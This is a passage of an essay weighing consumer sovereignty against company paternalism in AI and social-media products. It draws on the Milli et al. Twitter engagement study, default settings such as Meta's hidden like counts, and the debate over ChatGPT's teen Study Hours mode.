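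Defenders of consumer sovereignty can accept that users make mistakes and still argue that users know far more about their own lives than a company does, and have to live with the results. They can add that a company that sets out to improve people has its own interests, and that any error it makes reaches hundreds of millions of them. Votes and visits at least come from users, unlike a company's theory of what is good for them. Defenders can also say that adults have the right to make their own mistakes. People who protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less warm model could have made all of these arguments.

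The usual reply is that "what users like" covers several preferences of the same person. Ana clicks for the full solution on Thursday night and gives it a thumbs up, but after the exam she wishes she had worked through the problems. The click, the rating and the considered judgement are all hers, so respecting Ana doesn't settle which of them the company should follow, and a company that trains on clicks has made that choice for her.

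Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, show how far such preferences can diverge. For each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. The algorithm chose posts by predicting what people would engage with, and Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with it. Milli and colleagues mixed the posts together and asked each person, for every post, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

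Twitter users spent more time with the algorithm's feed, though they said they didn't want its political content. They liked its posts overall only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 SD, and liked its political posts less, by 0.18 SD. The posts it chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD, and left people feeling worse about their political opponents.

Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's posts by those answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. Partisanship fell mostly because posts by the other side were removed. Hostility fell mostly because attacks on the reader's own side were removed, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People had only about 20 posts to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so they might have kept civil posts by opponents if more had been available.

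A defender of consumer sovereignty can use this result to answer the reply. Nobody has shown that what people say on reflection is what they really want. Saying in a survey that you want documentaries commits you to nothing, and someone who then watches comedies every night may be getting more out of them. The Twitter users' stated preferences were partly a wish not to hear from people they disagree with. The survey's author can also influence the answers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers can be used to justify a controversial change. On this view, users' "considered judgement" may reflect the values of whoever wrote the question rather than their own.

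This is a good answer, but it doesn't restore the original argument, because if no record of a person's preferences has automatic authority, clicks and votes don't have it either. The answer does suggest that users, rather than a company or a researcher, should decide which preference the product follows.

In practice few people look for such a choice. Most platforms at the workshop reported that no more than a few percent of users touch the controls over what they see. When Meta let people hide the number of likes, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the number by default and let people bring it back, 35% left it hidden. The default therefore greatly affects what people see, even when many of them change it. The company has to choose a default, but it can keep the alternative available. Making short corrections the default for Ana, with full solutions one click away, is much less paternalistic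 than refusing to give her solutions at all.

In ChatGPT's teen version, a teenager or a parent with a linked account can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a mode that gives hints instead of answers. The teenager can leave this mode by deleting a short prefix from the message. Within the mode, a pop-up often offers a button labelled "Show me the answer". OpenAI says the pop-up gives teenagers agency, while Common Sense Media wants the button removed whenever the mode is on. In Common Sense Media's tests outside the mode, ChatGPT completed all 80 homework assignments, although a reminder about studying had appeared in 91% of the runs.

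If a parent set the Study Hours, the dispute is about how much authority parents should have, and most people accept more paternalism towards a 13-year-old than an adult. If the teenager set them on Sunday, both sides can claim to respect her choice, since OpenAI follows what she wants on Thursday night and Common Sense Media would hold her to what she planned. OpenAI could ask her on Sunday whether she wants to be held to her plan or be free to change her mind on the night, and offer a version of Study Hours that she can cancel for tomorrow but not for tonight.
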